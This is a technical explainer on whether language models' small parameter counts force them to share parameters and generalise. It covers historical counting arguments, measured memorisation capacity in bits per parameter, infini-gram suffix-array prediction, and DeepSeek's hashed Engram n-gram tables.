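# Do fewer parameters than word patterns force a language model to share parameters? The counting argument and superposition

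## The argument, its origins and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. ChatGPT and its competitors use language models that are neural networks, and they write by repeatedly choosing a next piece and adding it to the text. People who make the counting argument compare the number of different word sequences that could occur with the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in the model. Because the first number is far larger, they conclude that the model must reuse its parameters across many sequences and therefore cannot merely store the text it was trained on.

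### Terms

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. After "fish and", a model of English will give "chips" a high probability of coming next and "of" a very low one. It computes these probabilities from its parameters, the adjustable numbers that many writers call weights or connection strengths. Training starts with random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them, over a great deal of text, to make the actual next token more probable. After training, the parameters stay fixed. The network uses them and the text in front of it to compute intermediate numbers, layer by layer. These are called activations, and they differ between "fish and" and "salt and".

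An n-gram, or word pattern, is a particular sequence of n tokens. If each word is one token, "fish and chips" is a 3-gram, or trigram. The most direct way to predict text is to keep a lookup table with a separate entry for each pattern. *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024) reports a lecture in which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton used "fish and chips" to explain old-fashioned autocomplete. In his example, the program looks up "fish and", finds that "chips" often came next, and predicts "chips".

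Generalisation is correct prediction on text that was not in the training data. If "haddock and" never occurs in the training text, the table has no entry for it and gives no prediction, but a program that correctly predicts "chips" generalises. Memorisation is information that a model holds about particular training examples beyond what the general regularities of the data would supply. If one web page gives a chip shop's telephone number and the model can complete it, the model has memorised the number, since no regularity of English would yield those digits. The high probability of "chips" after "fish and" is harder to classify, because it could come from an entry for that phrase or from something more general, and the prediction alone does not show which.

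A shared parameter is one whose value affects the model's output on more than one pattern. A strict lookup table has no shared parameters. Hinton illustrated the difference in a 2023 radio interview, On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, by comparing a filing cabinet with a hologram. A filing cabinet keeps each memory in a separate file. A hologram stores the whole image in every part, so if you cut it in half, each half still shows the whole image, only fuzzier.

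### The argument in four steps

1. The word patterns that could occur outnumber the model's parameters.
2. So the patterns cannot each have parameters of their own.
3. So the patterns share parameters.
4. So the model has learned general structure and does not only memorise.

The first step is arithmetic. The second and third concern storage, and people often invoke superposition in the third, meaning that a layer of the network represents more features than it has dimensions. The fourth is a claim about what the model has learned. Any of these inferences could fail while the others hold, so the following sections test each one separately.

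### Too many parameters: 1963 and 2003

The comparison is older than neural language models. Its first well-known use was in 1963, when the psychologist George Miller and the linguist Noam Chomsky made it in *Finitary Models of Language Users*. They used it against a statistical model that picks each word with a probability that depends on the k words before it. With a vocabulary of D words, there are Dᵏ possible contexts, and a statistician or a child has to learn the probabilities for all of them.

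Miller and Chomsky estimated how large k must be from an ordinary sentence, "The people who called and wanted to rent your house ... are from California", with enough words in the gap that the subject "people" is the second word and its plural verb "are" is the seventeenth. To get the verb right, the model must look back at least 15 words. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, that requires 1,000¹⁵, or 10⁴⁵, parameters. They then made the opposing case as generous as they could, supposing that a child learns sequences of grammatical categories instead of words and that only about four categories can follow at any point. This reduces the count to 4¹⁵, or about 10⁹. But they noted that a childhood lasts about 10⁸ seconds, so the child would still have to set about ten parameters every second.

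Miller and Chomsky argued that no child hears enough language to estimate 10⁹ parameters. They did not say that the child's brain lacks room for that many. Kornai accordingly reads the paper as a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which depends on how little language a learner hears. Miller and Chomsky concluded that the word-by-word model is the wrong account of speakers, not that a system with fewer parameters would have to discover grammar.

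Forty years later, in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) proposed a way round the same combinatorial explosion, which they call the curse of dimensionality. Assigning a probability to every possible sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 10⁵⁰ − 1 free parameters, one fewer than the number of sequences because the probabilities must add up to 1. Worse, a sequence the model is given in use is likely to differ from every sequence in its training text.

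The usual remedy at the time was an n-gram table with a fallback rule. The table holds next-word probabilities for short contexts that occur often enough in the training text, typically the last two words. Where a context has no entry, the program uses a shorter one. It calculates a new sentence's probability from short overlapping pieces. Bengio and colleagues objected that such a table leaves out everything more than a word or two back and doesn't capture similarity between words. Having "The cat is walking in the bedroom" in the training text ought to make "A dog was running in a room" almost as likely, but the table has no way to connect the two sentences.

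Their network gives each word its own row of numbers (30, 60 or 100 of them in the experiments) and computes the probabilities for the next word from the rows of the words before it. The rows are parameters, and training adjusts them along with the rest. The network uses the same row for "cat" at every position in every sentence, so when training on one sentence changes that row, it changes the predictions for every other sentence with "cat" in the context. Words with similar roles also tend to get similar rows. Because the network is a smooth function, similar rows give similar probabilities, so the effect of training on the cat sentence carries over to the dog sentence and to sentences that mix words from the two.

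The saving is easy to work out. For a vocabulary of |V| words, m numbers per word, a window of n words (counting the one to be predicted) and h units in the network's hidden layer, the number of parameters is

|V|(1 + nm + h) + h(1 + (n − 1)m).

The number of parameters grows linearly with the vocabulary size and the window length, while the table grows exponentially with the window length. With a vocabulary of 17,000 words, 60 numbers per word, a window of five words and 50 hidden units, the formula gives about 6 million parameters. A table with an entry for every five-word sequence over the same vocabulary would need about 1.4 × 10²¹ entries.

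Bengio and colleagues deliberately built parameter sharing into their model so that it would generalise. The counting argument runs in the opposite direction, from a small number of parameters to sharing, and from sharing to general structure. Bengio and colleagues also got better predictions when they combined the network with an ordinary trigram table, so shared parameters and stored patterns can work together in one system.

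### The present dispute

Hinton has made the modern version of the argument several times, most fully in a June 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett, which The Singju Post transcribed. He had asked GPT-4, when it could not search the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that their time and energy scales are very different but that both are chain reactions, because a hotter heap generates heat faster and a bomb with more neutrons generates neutrons faster. Hinton believes that the model had already formed this analogy during training. He argues that it has about a trillion connections, compared with a person's 100 trillion, but has to hold thousands of times more knowledge. It must therefore compress, and "to compress information, you need to see analogies between different things". Encoding the idea of a chain reaction once, and then how particular chain reactions differ,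 takes less capacity than encoding each of them separately.

In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast episode, Hinton says more generally that large models look for "common structure" because using it to encode things is more efficient. GPT-4's answer is evidence that it can produce the analogy when asked. But Hinton is inferring from the numbers that the analogy was already in the weights and that a shortage of weights put it there, and he presents this as something he believes.

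Hinton compares the number of connections with the amount of knowledge a model must actually hold, whereas step 1 compares it with the number of word sequences that could ever occur. His argument also differs from Miller and Chomsky's of 1963, in which a child has too little time to learn the parameters, because his network has too few parameters. In a StarTalk conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton observed that a person has about 100 trillion connections but lives for only two or three billion seconds, and so has far more connections than experiences. A language model has perhaps a hundredth of the connections and thousands of times the experience.

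The best-known statement of the opposing view is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of word forms from its training data, based on how those forms tend to combine and without reference to what they mean. Hinton rejects this view. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), he said the claim that models are "just stochastic parrots" and understand nothing is "deeply wrong". In the lecture that Buntz reported, he called the idea that models store a lot of text and make a pastiche of it "nonsense". He told the New Yorker writer Joshua Rothman, in a 2023 profile that Scanlan published with annotations, that one could say the bits of his body are made from bits of other animals, because he eats them, but that this would be very misleading. Digestion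 breaks food down into tiny components before the body builds anything from them.

Bender and her colleagues denied that meaning is involved when a language model stitches linguistic forms together. They had no need to claim that models store whole texts, because a system that works this way can produce sentences nobody has written before. Hinton replies partly to their claim and partly to the cruder idea that models store whole texts, and the phrase "only memorisation" covers both.

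### Three versions of "only memorisation"

The crudest account of a language model is that it stores a very large, well-indexed collection of texts and that every output is a passage from it. Miller and Chomsky considered an automaton that lists all the grammatical sentences it hears. They called the example trivial, because people produce and understand an unlimited variety of new sentences. A similar idea still comes up. On StarTalk, the host, Neil deGrasse Tyson, objected that a network whose training covered every way a bird can appear in a picture would be "just going off a lookup table". Hinton replied that one could build a system that only remembered its data, but that a neural network finds regularities and applies them to new cases. He added that the network "won't literally remember the data at all", which is a much stronger claim than the counting argument needs.

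In a second version, the model is a table of short patterns with fallback rules, like the n-gram programs that Bengio and colleagues set out to beat. Such a table does produce new text, so a model's ability to write new sentences does not count against this version. *Finitary Models of Language Users* reprints a sample in which runs of five words follow the frequencies of English, beginning "road in the country was insane especially in dreary rooms". Each short stretch is passable English, but the text does not make sense as a whole. Anyone who applies this version to a present-day model is claiming that it differs from those earlier programs only in having longer patterns and better fallback rules.

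According to the third version, the model generalises, but what it generalises is shallow, such as which words appear in similar contexts or what sort of answer usually follows a certain sort of question. The stochastic parrot falls somewhere between this version and the table. Bengio's network generalises from cats to dogs because the two words are used in similar ways in text. This would satisfy someone who asks for generalisation, but might well not persuade someone who holds the third version.

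Hinton gives an example of shallow generalisation in people. A boat has a captain and 35 sheep on board; how old is the captain? He says many children of ten or eleven will answer 35, because it is a plausible age for a captain and the only number in the problem. He adds that AI systems sometimes fall for such puzzles too. A child can answer 35 without having seen the problem before. The child has learned that answers to arithmetic problems come from the numbers on the page, and has applied this general rule to a new case where it does not hold.

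## Counting word patterns and counting what a model can store

"Word patterns" in the argument's first step can mean all the sequences that the vocabulary allows, the sequences that resemble real language, or the sequences that occur in the training text. These counts differ greatly. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of storage, because a parameter with more digits can hold more information. To show that a model has too little storage, one has to choose the right count of patterns, then compare the information in those patterns with the model's capacity, both in bits.

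### Possible, plausible and present patterns

A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ sequences of n tokens. With V = 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish.

Counting the plausible texts requires the entropy of the language, H, which is the average number of bits needed to specify the next token to someone who has read the text so far and knows the statistics of the language. A typical text of n tokens has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿᴴ. Since probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, there can be only about 2ⁿᴴ such texts. If every token were equally likely at every point, H would be log₂ V and the formula would give Vⁿ again, but real text is much more predictable.

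*Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) estimates H for English by measuring how uncertain the next word is when up to three words before it are known. On Google's One Billion Words, a standard collection of English text, the best language models of the time needed about 4.55 bits per word, at least 0.89 bits more than the theoretical limit. The limit is therefore at most 3.66 bits per word, equivalent to a choice between about 13 equally likely words.

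The third count has a simple ceiling. A text of T tokens has at most T places where a sequence can start, so it cannot contain more than T different sequences of any one length. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of one of Meta's Llama 3 models, which has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. If each word counts as one token, the three counts are roughly:

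| Length n | Possible (Vⁿ) | Plausible (2ⁿᴴ) | Present in 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁴⁷ | 10¹¹ | at most 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| 20 | 10⁹⁴ | 10²² | at most 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| 40 | 10¹⁸⁸ | 10⁴⁴ | at most 1.5 × 10¹³ |

The training text is long enough to contain every plausible ten-word sequence over a hundred times. Beyond about 12 words, it is too short to contain every plausible sequence, and at 20 words it can contain at most one in every 700 million.

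The middle column gives only orders of magnitude. The formula undercounts short sequences because their opening words have little before them to narrow the choice. It probably overcounts long ones because text keeps getting more predictable as the context grows. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four language models to measure how many bits it takes to encode the next piece of real text, given the text before it. This number was still falling slowly after 10,000 characters of context on web pages and Wikipedia, but it seemed to level off on poetry. If it never stopped falling, the entropy per character could go to zero, and H would have no fixed positive value to put into the formula.

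A lookup table of the training text only needs entries for sequences that occur in that text, so its size doesn't depend on the 10⁹⁴ possible sequences. But a user can type any of those sequences, and the model will still produce probabilities for the next token, while a strict lookup table has no entry for most of them. The number of possible patterns therefore matters for how a model handles new text, while its room to memorise the training text depends on how many patterns that text contains.

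### One table that fits and one that does not

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table that gives one next token for every two-token context has 50,000² = 2.5 billion entries. Each entry takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. The table doesn't have to store the contexts themselves. If the tokens are numbered from 0 to 49,999, the entry for token a followed by token b can go in position 50,000a + b, where a program can look it up directly. The whole table takes 39 billion bits, or about 4.9 GB. An 8-billion-parameter model with 16 bits per parameter takes 16 GB, more than three times as much.

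The table fits within the model's parameters because it records only one continuation for each context and leaves out the other 49,999. A table with a separate probability for every continuation would need an entry for each of the 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token patterns, over 15,000 times the number of parameters. Comparing the number of patterns with the number of parameters is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has room for them, because the storage they need also depends on what the model has to output.

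One more token of context multiplies the table's size by 50,000, to 1.25 × 10¹⁴ entries, which take about 244 TB. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each has 2 TB of raw storage, less than a hundredth of that. Leaving out contexts that never occur in the training text would shrink the table. The 15 trillion tokens contain at most 15 trillion different three-token contexts, whose entries would take at most 29 TB, plus some space to record which contexts have entries. The actual figure would be lower because real text often repeats short contexts. But a full table for even three-token contexts is too large for the model to store, and present-day models use contexts of thousands of tokens.

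### Why parameters have to be converted to bits

Each parameter can store only a limited amount of information because computers give it a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32. Without a limit on its digits, a single number could store all the text in a library, encoded as the digits after the decimal point.

A model with P parameters of b bits each can be in at most 2^(Pb) different states. Suppose it has to store an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, for each of N inputs. There are 2^N ways to assign the labels, and each one requires a different state of the model, so Pb must be at least N. This sets a minimum for the total number of bits, but not for P alone.

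Almost all current language models are transformers, which have attention layers that combine information from different positions in the text and feed-forward layers that process each position separately. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that a transformer can store arbitrary labels for N input sequences with a parameter count P of about √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no transformer can do so with substantially fewer parameters.

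In their construction, a feed-forward network first turns each token into a number. A single attention layer then averages these numbers over the sequence, which gives each sequence its own identifying number, and another feed-forward network computes the label from that number. The proof requires the vectors for different tokens to be at least a minimum distance apart. Earlier work that they cite had shown that without some such separation, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to N.

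Saving parameters this way requires about √N bits of precision per parameter. For a trillion labels, that means roughly a million parameters of a million bits each. The total is again about N bits, close to the minimum from counting states. A million ordinary 16-bit parameters can hold at most 16 million bits, so they cannot store arbitrary labels for more than 16 million inputs.

So a model can memorise every pattern with far fewer parameters than patterns, if its parameters are precise enough. Having too few bits is what makes this impossible. The result is also a problem for the argument's last step. In Kajitsuka and Sato's network, all N labels depend on the same √N parameters, which is extreme parameter sharing, but the labels are arbitrary and have no general structure to learn.

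### How much trained models store

A 16-bit parameter can't hold more than 16 bits, but training may not be able to use them all. To measure how many it can use, Morris and colleagues trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Models can't generalise from this text, because no sequence helps predict another. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits.

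They measured storage by how well the trained model could compress the sequences. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, it takes −log₂ p bits to specify that token to someone who has the model. A model that has learned nothing gives each token a probability of 1/2,048, so specifying the correct one takes the full 11 bits. If training has raised the probability of the correct token to 1/2, specifying it takes only 1 bit, and the other 10 must be in the model. Adding up these reductions over all the training sequences gives the number of bits the model has stored.

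Morris and colleagues used transformers of the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They trained each one on larger and larger sets of sequences, for a million steps each time. The models stored small sets completely. On larger sets, the total amount stored levelled off at a limit roughly proportional to the number of parameters. This limit, the model's capacity, was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

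Numerical precision made little difference. Across models of various shapes, the average stored was 3.51 bits per parameter in a 16-bit format (bf16) and 3.83 in a 32-bit format (fp32), so doubling the bits used for each parameter increased the amount stored by only 9%. Individual models ranged from 2.86 to 4.23 bits per parameter, so 3.6 is a reasonable average for networks of this kind but doesn't hold for each one.

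Earlier, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a lower figure, 2 bits per parameter, with a different method. They trained models on invented facts, such as the attributes of fictitious people, and counted the bits of factual knowledge the models had acquired. The models could use this knowledge in other tasks, not only recite the sentences they had seen. The figure held even when each parameter was reduced to 8 bits. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

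The measured value depends on the set-up. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the random-token method to LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of an existing model while its own parameters stay fixed. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Training all the parameters of the same model gave 3.95 bits, close to the 32-bit result of Morris and colleagues. When Tan and colleagues tested the trained models on random sequences not used in training, the models saved less than a quarter of a bit on each, so what they had stored was specific to the training sequences.

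How much the adapters stored depended on where their parameters were in the network as well as how many they had. Adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the feed-forward layers but only 2.03 in the attention layers. In another test, Tan and colleagues attached a larger adapter to a network with random, untrained parameters, and the adapter stored just 0.71 bits per parameter. The untrained network's outputs were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%, whatever the adapter contained. When they added one trainable number to rescale the outputs, storage rose to 3.23 bits per parameter, more than the same adapter stored on a trained network.

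Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, found that the number of facts a small transformer could learn grew exponentially with its width. At first sight, this contradicts the earlier studies, which found that storage grew in proportion to the number of parameters. They trained transformers on random facts of the form (subject, relation, object) and looked for the narrowest model that could learn every fact in the set. Their largest set had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. Each fact carries log₂ 16,640 ≈ 14 bits, so the set carries about 700,000 bits. A model with only 4,617 parameters in its layers learned it, which would be about 150 bits per parameter, several times what a 32-bit number can hold.

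The explanation is the embedding table, which has a row of trainable numbers for every token. Basareh and colleagues gave each entity its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts, and for the largest set it held 99% of all the parameters. When they counted every parameter, the six largest sets gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. The exponential growth is real, but it describes only the part of the network outside the embedding table.

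The estimates range from 2 to 4 bits partly because the experiments count different things. In a random string, every partial improvement in a token's probability adds to the total. Basareh and colleagues required the model to get every fact right, so they report the size needed to learn even the hardest fact. Models that learn facts from sentences also use capacity to learn how the sentences express them.

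Training time also has a large effect on measured capacity. According to Basareh and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter applies when the model sees each fact 1,000 times in training, and it falls to 1 bit with 100 exposures. When Tan and colleagues trained all the parameters of their small model, they measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and the figure was still rising slowly. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on random labels and got a much lower estimate for whole models, 0.785 bits per parameter.

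All these measurements are lower bounds, because each comes from one training method run for a limited time, and other settings of the same parameters might store more. Morris and colleagues say this of their own figure, since training is not guaranteed to find the best setting. On their largest datasets, the models ended below the plateau, apparently because a million steps were too few. The only firm upper bound is the number of bits in the parameters, so the capacity of a model with 16-bit parameters is between about 3.5 and 16 bits per parameter.

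Eight billion parameters is also far more than 20 million, and nobody has repeated the random-string experiment from scratch at the larger size. But there is indirect evidence that storage keeps growing with the number of parameters. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure. The logarithm of the number of parameters accounted for 91% of the variation in their scores. Newer models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. These results don't give a figure in bits, but they are what we would expect if each obscure fact takes up a roughly fixed amount of room.

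### Capacity against training text

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. That is about 0.0019 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. English carries up to 3.66 bits per word on the estimate above, so storing all the text could take nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound, but even at 16 bits, the most a parameter could hold, the model has only 0.0085 bits for each training token, which is too few by a factor of more than 400. The entropy of long texts may well be lower than 3.66 bits per word, but it would have to be less than a hundredth of a bit for the training text to fit. Even then, the model would have no room for the knowledge of English that makes the text compressible.

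This calculation starts from the number of tokens because the file size that Morris and colleagues give for the same training text, around 7 TB, looks too small. For 15 trillion tokens, that is less than half a byte per token. Scheibner and colleagues found that English web text averages 4.79 characters per token with a Llama model's tokenizer. At one byte per character, the text would take up about 72 TB, roughly ten times as much.

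The shortage comes from the amount of training text. If the same 8-billion-parameter model were trained on only a billion tokens, the text would carry at most about 3.7 billion bits, an eighth of the model's measured capacity. The model would have room to memorise all of it, even though there would still be 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens. The shortage is also smaller for larger models. With a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, each token gets 0.24 bits at the measured capacity, which is too little by a factor of 15. At the full 16 bits per parameter, each token gets just over 1 bit, which is too little by a factor of between 3 and 4. The conclusion still holds for a model of that size, but it depends much more on the accuracy of the capacity and entropy estimates.

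A model can also use its storage more unevenly than an average per token suggests. If the 8-billion-parameter model used all 28.8 billion bits for perfectly compressed English, it could hold nearly 80,000 books of 100,000 words each. Real models need much of that capacity for other things, but some texts, such as software licences, prayers and famous speeches, appear repeatedly in web data, and repetition strongly affects what a model stores. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter for three passes over data in which they had planted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. So although a model of this size cannot hold all of its training text, it can hold much of the text that is repeated there, including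 long passages from popular books.

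## Four ways a small model can cover a large number of patterns

The argument's third step is that word patterns share parameters because there are too few for each pattern to have its own. But in an ordinary transformer, patterns would share parameters even if there were enough. The open question is what kind of sharing this is, because a system can cover far more patterns than it has entries without capturing anything general about them.

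### Sharing that comes from the architecture

A transformer processes each token by multiplying its activations by a series of weight matrices. A dense transformer, the simplest design, uses all its matrices for every token. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study from Peking University and DeepSeek, describes a dense model with 4.1 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are used for every token. The other 0.3 billion match the size of the embedding table, which has a row of 2,560 numbers for each of about 129,000 tokens. Patterns that contain the same token also share its row, as they did in Bengio's network.

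In many recent models, tokens share fewer parameters. The feed-forward layers of a mixture-of-experts model are divided into separate blocks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. Cheng and colleagues also trained a model of this kind, which has 26.7 billion parameters and again uses 3.8 billion for any one token. In most of its layers, each token goes to 6 of 72 experts, plus two more that process every token. If tokens are spread evenly, each of the 72 processes one token in twelve, or about 22 billion of the 262 billion training tokens.

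None of this depends on how many patterns there are. If someone trained the dense model on a single page, every pattern on that page would still pass through the same 3.8 billion parameters.

Using the same matrices for two patterns doesn't guarantee that any particular weight affects both. A feed-forward layer contains many units, each of which adds up its inputs and, in common designs, outputs roughly zero unless the total is high enough. One could set the weights so that a unit responds to only one pattern and raises the probability of the right next token. The model would multiply by that unit's weights at every token, but they would affect the model's output on only that pattern, so they would not count as shared parameters. A layer made entirely of such units would be a lookup table, with a unit for every pattern. A model with fewer parameters than patterns has too few units for a complete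 table of this kind, though many other arrangements remain possible.

### Falling back to shorter patterns

An n-gram table can leave out most patterns and still cover all of them by using a fallback rule for the missing ones. It then always gives a prediction, but if "haddock and" is missing from the table, the prediction is the same as for any other missing phrase that ends in "and".

Such tables get very large as the patterns get longer. According to *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), a table of all the five-token patterns in 1.4 trillion tokens of text would take 28 TB. Earlier programs therefore usually stopped at five tokens and kept only the frequent patterns. The system Liu and colleagues built, also called Infini-gram, has no limit on pattern length because it stores the training text itself instead of a table of patterns.

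The text takes 2 bytes per token, and an index called a suffix array takes another 5. The index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there, so all the places where "fish and" occurs are next to each other. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the search range, then counts the entries from first to last to get the number of times the phrase occurs. It counts "fish and chips" the same way and divides that count by the first to get the probability of "chips" after "fish and".

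For the 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes about 10 TB, roughly a third of the space needed for the table of five-token patterns, and it covers patterns of every length. Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens in all, which contain at least 2 quadrillion different patterns, or about 400 for every stored token. This is possible because a single copy of a sentence contains every shorter sequence within it. The patterns therefore share storage without the program having learned anything general about them.

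To predict the next token, infini-gram finds the longest ending of the text so far that occurs anywhere in its collection, and predicts whatever followed it there. Liu and colleagues tested this with 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. They counted a prediction as correct if it gave the actual next token more than half of the probability. Infini-gram was right for 47% of tokens, while a model limited to five-token patterns was right for 29%. The typical match was six tokens long. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, infini-gram was right more than 75% of the time.

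Some of this success must come from quotations and stock passages, since removing documents with heavy overlap doesn't remove every repeated sentence. Infini-gram was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names once they had begun, but poor at producing the first token of a name, which usually requires knowing a fact. Even so, it predicted nearly half the tokens of unfamiliar documents. Its designers built in the assumption that the most recent words matter most, and everything else in it is a record of where phrases occur.

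Correct predictions on new text therefore don't rule out that a language model is a table of patterns with a fallback rule. Infini-gram also correctly predicts some tokens that neural models predict poorly. It was right more than 20% of the time on the tokens to which Meta's Llama 2 models gave the lowest probabilities.

Infini-gram's index for the 360 billion tokens takes about 2.5 TB, over 150 times as much space as an 8-billion-parameter model with 16 bits per parameter. A model of that size could imitate infini-gram only by dropping most of the text. It would then fall back to short patterns more often and predict less well, but it would still always make a prediction.

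### Hashing, where unrelated patterns share storage

A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns any pattern into a number within a chosen range, which can serve as an address in a store. Every pattern gets an address, including those that never occurred in training. If there are more patterns than addresses, some patterns must share an address, which is called a collision. Because the calculation scrambles its input, patterns that collide usually have nothing else in common.

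Talbot and Osborne (2007), in *Randomised Language Modelling for Statistical Machine Translation*, stored n-grams this way in a Bloom filter. The filter starts as a long row of bits, all set to 0. To add a pattern, the program computes several addresses for it and sets the bits there to 1. To check whether a pattern is in the store, it computes the same addresses and reads the bits. If any of them is 0, the pattern is not in the store. If they are all 1, the pattern is probably there, but other patterns may together have set those bits.

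With ten bits per pattern and seven hash functions, the filter wrongly accepts about one absent pattern in 120. An exact list of a billion five-word patterns from a vocabulary of 50,000 words needs about 50 bits per pattern, even with the best possible encoding. Talbot and Osborne accepted occasional errors so that their translation system could use more text and longer patterns. The errors are random, so the patterns that the filter wrongly accepts need not resemble anything in the training text.

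DeepSeek's Engram, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in January 2026, puts a hashed table inside a transformer. They hash the n-grams because there are far too many to give each its own entry, so the first two steps of the counting argument led them to collisions, with no general structure needed. Engram's table contains rows of trainable numbers. In the version that Cheng and colleagues tested, it does the following at each position in the text:

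1. It treats variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same token, which reduces the vocabulary by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens and puts them through eight hash functions, called hash heads. Each head has its own table and picks one row from it. Engram then does the same with the last three tokens, using eight more heads.
3. It joins the 16 rows into a single vector.
4. It compares this vector with the current activations, which carry information about the earlier text, and computes a number between 0 and 1, called the gate. It multiplies the retrieved information by the gate and adds the result to the activations.

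Using several heads makes collisions much less harmful. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a recent model that uses Engram, has 768 million rows. The model has 24 heads in each of two layers, or about 16 million rows per head, and it also uses four-token patterns. Its simplified vocabulary of 99,092 tokens allows 9.8 billion pairs, or about 600 for every row in a head. The ratio rises to about 60 million per row for three-token patterns and about 6 trillion for four-token patterns.

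If the hash functions behave like random choices, two given pairs have a 1 in 16 million chance of getting the same row from a particular head, and a chance of about 10⁻⁵⁸ of matching in all eight heads. Many pairs may share a row, but each pair's combination of eight rows is practically unique.

For a pattern that never occurred in training, Engram retrieves rows that training adjusted for other patterns, so the result is close to noise, which the gate can suppress. Chen and colleagues measured the gate in V4.1-Flash on the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?" It was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The gate also changes with context. For the words "a good", its strength (measured as a sum of squares) was 57 times greater in a phrase about the key to a good holiday than in one about a good and clear reason. A plain lookup table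 would return the same thing in both cases. Engram's rows are tied to particular patterns, but the gate uses the same calculation for every pattern to set how much the rows contribute.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how many of a model's parameters should go in the table. They kept total parameters and computation per token fixed, and moved parameters from the experts to the table. Models of 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters both predicted new text best when the table held 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token. With about 60% in the table, they did roughly as well as with no table, and beyond that they got worse.

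Prediction error fell only slightly, from 1.7248 to 1.7109 at the larger size, but the effect on test scores was clearer. Cheng and colleagues compared two models of 26.7 billion parameters, one of which had 5.7 billion of them in an Engram table in place of some of its experts. With the table, the score rose from 57.4 to 60.4 on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and from 50.9 to 55.9 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems.

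They attribute this to the work an ordinary transformer has to do to recognise fixed phrases. Their example, from earlier research, is the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", the activations represent a country in the first three layers and the title Princess of Wales in the next two. They don't represent Diana until the sixth. A lookup table can supply such information in one step. In the model with Engram, activations in layer 5 were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the model without it. If the explanation is right, part of the computation in an ordinary transformer's shared layers does what a lookup table could do.

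To find out what the table contributes, Cheng and colleagues set its output to zero. Their model kept 29% of its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but 93% on C3, a reading test that supplies a passage containing the answers. They warn that some of the loss may come from the disruption itself, since the model always had the table during training.

V4.1-Flash shows a similar split. Its tables take up 203 GB, or 40% of the model. When Chen and colleagues tested it without the tables, its accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people, places and works, fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. It still wrote well-formed answers, but most were factually wrong. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller fall on the same questions, from 44.2% to 20.9%. It also reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely changed,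 from 96.4% to 95.8%.

A fall in scores doesn't always show what a table holds, though. When Han and colleagues removed the n-gram table from another model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, its accuracy on the same mathematics problems fell from 90.8% to 13.0%. This is probably because the rest of that model can't work properly without the table, not because the table held the solutions. The results for V4.1-Flash are more informative because the loss is so concentrated in facts.

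The hash function puts no general structure into Engram, but training adds some. Each row in V4.1-Flash is a vector of 256 numbers. If the rows pointed in random directions, any 16 directions would account for about 6% of their total variation. Han and colleagues found 16 directions that account for 19–21% of the variation among the most frequently used rows.

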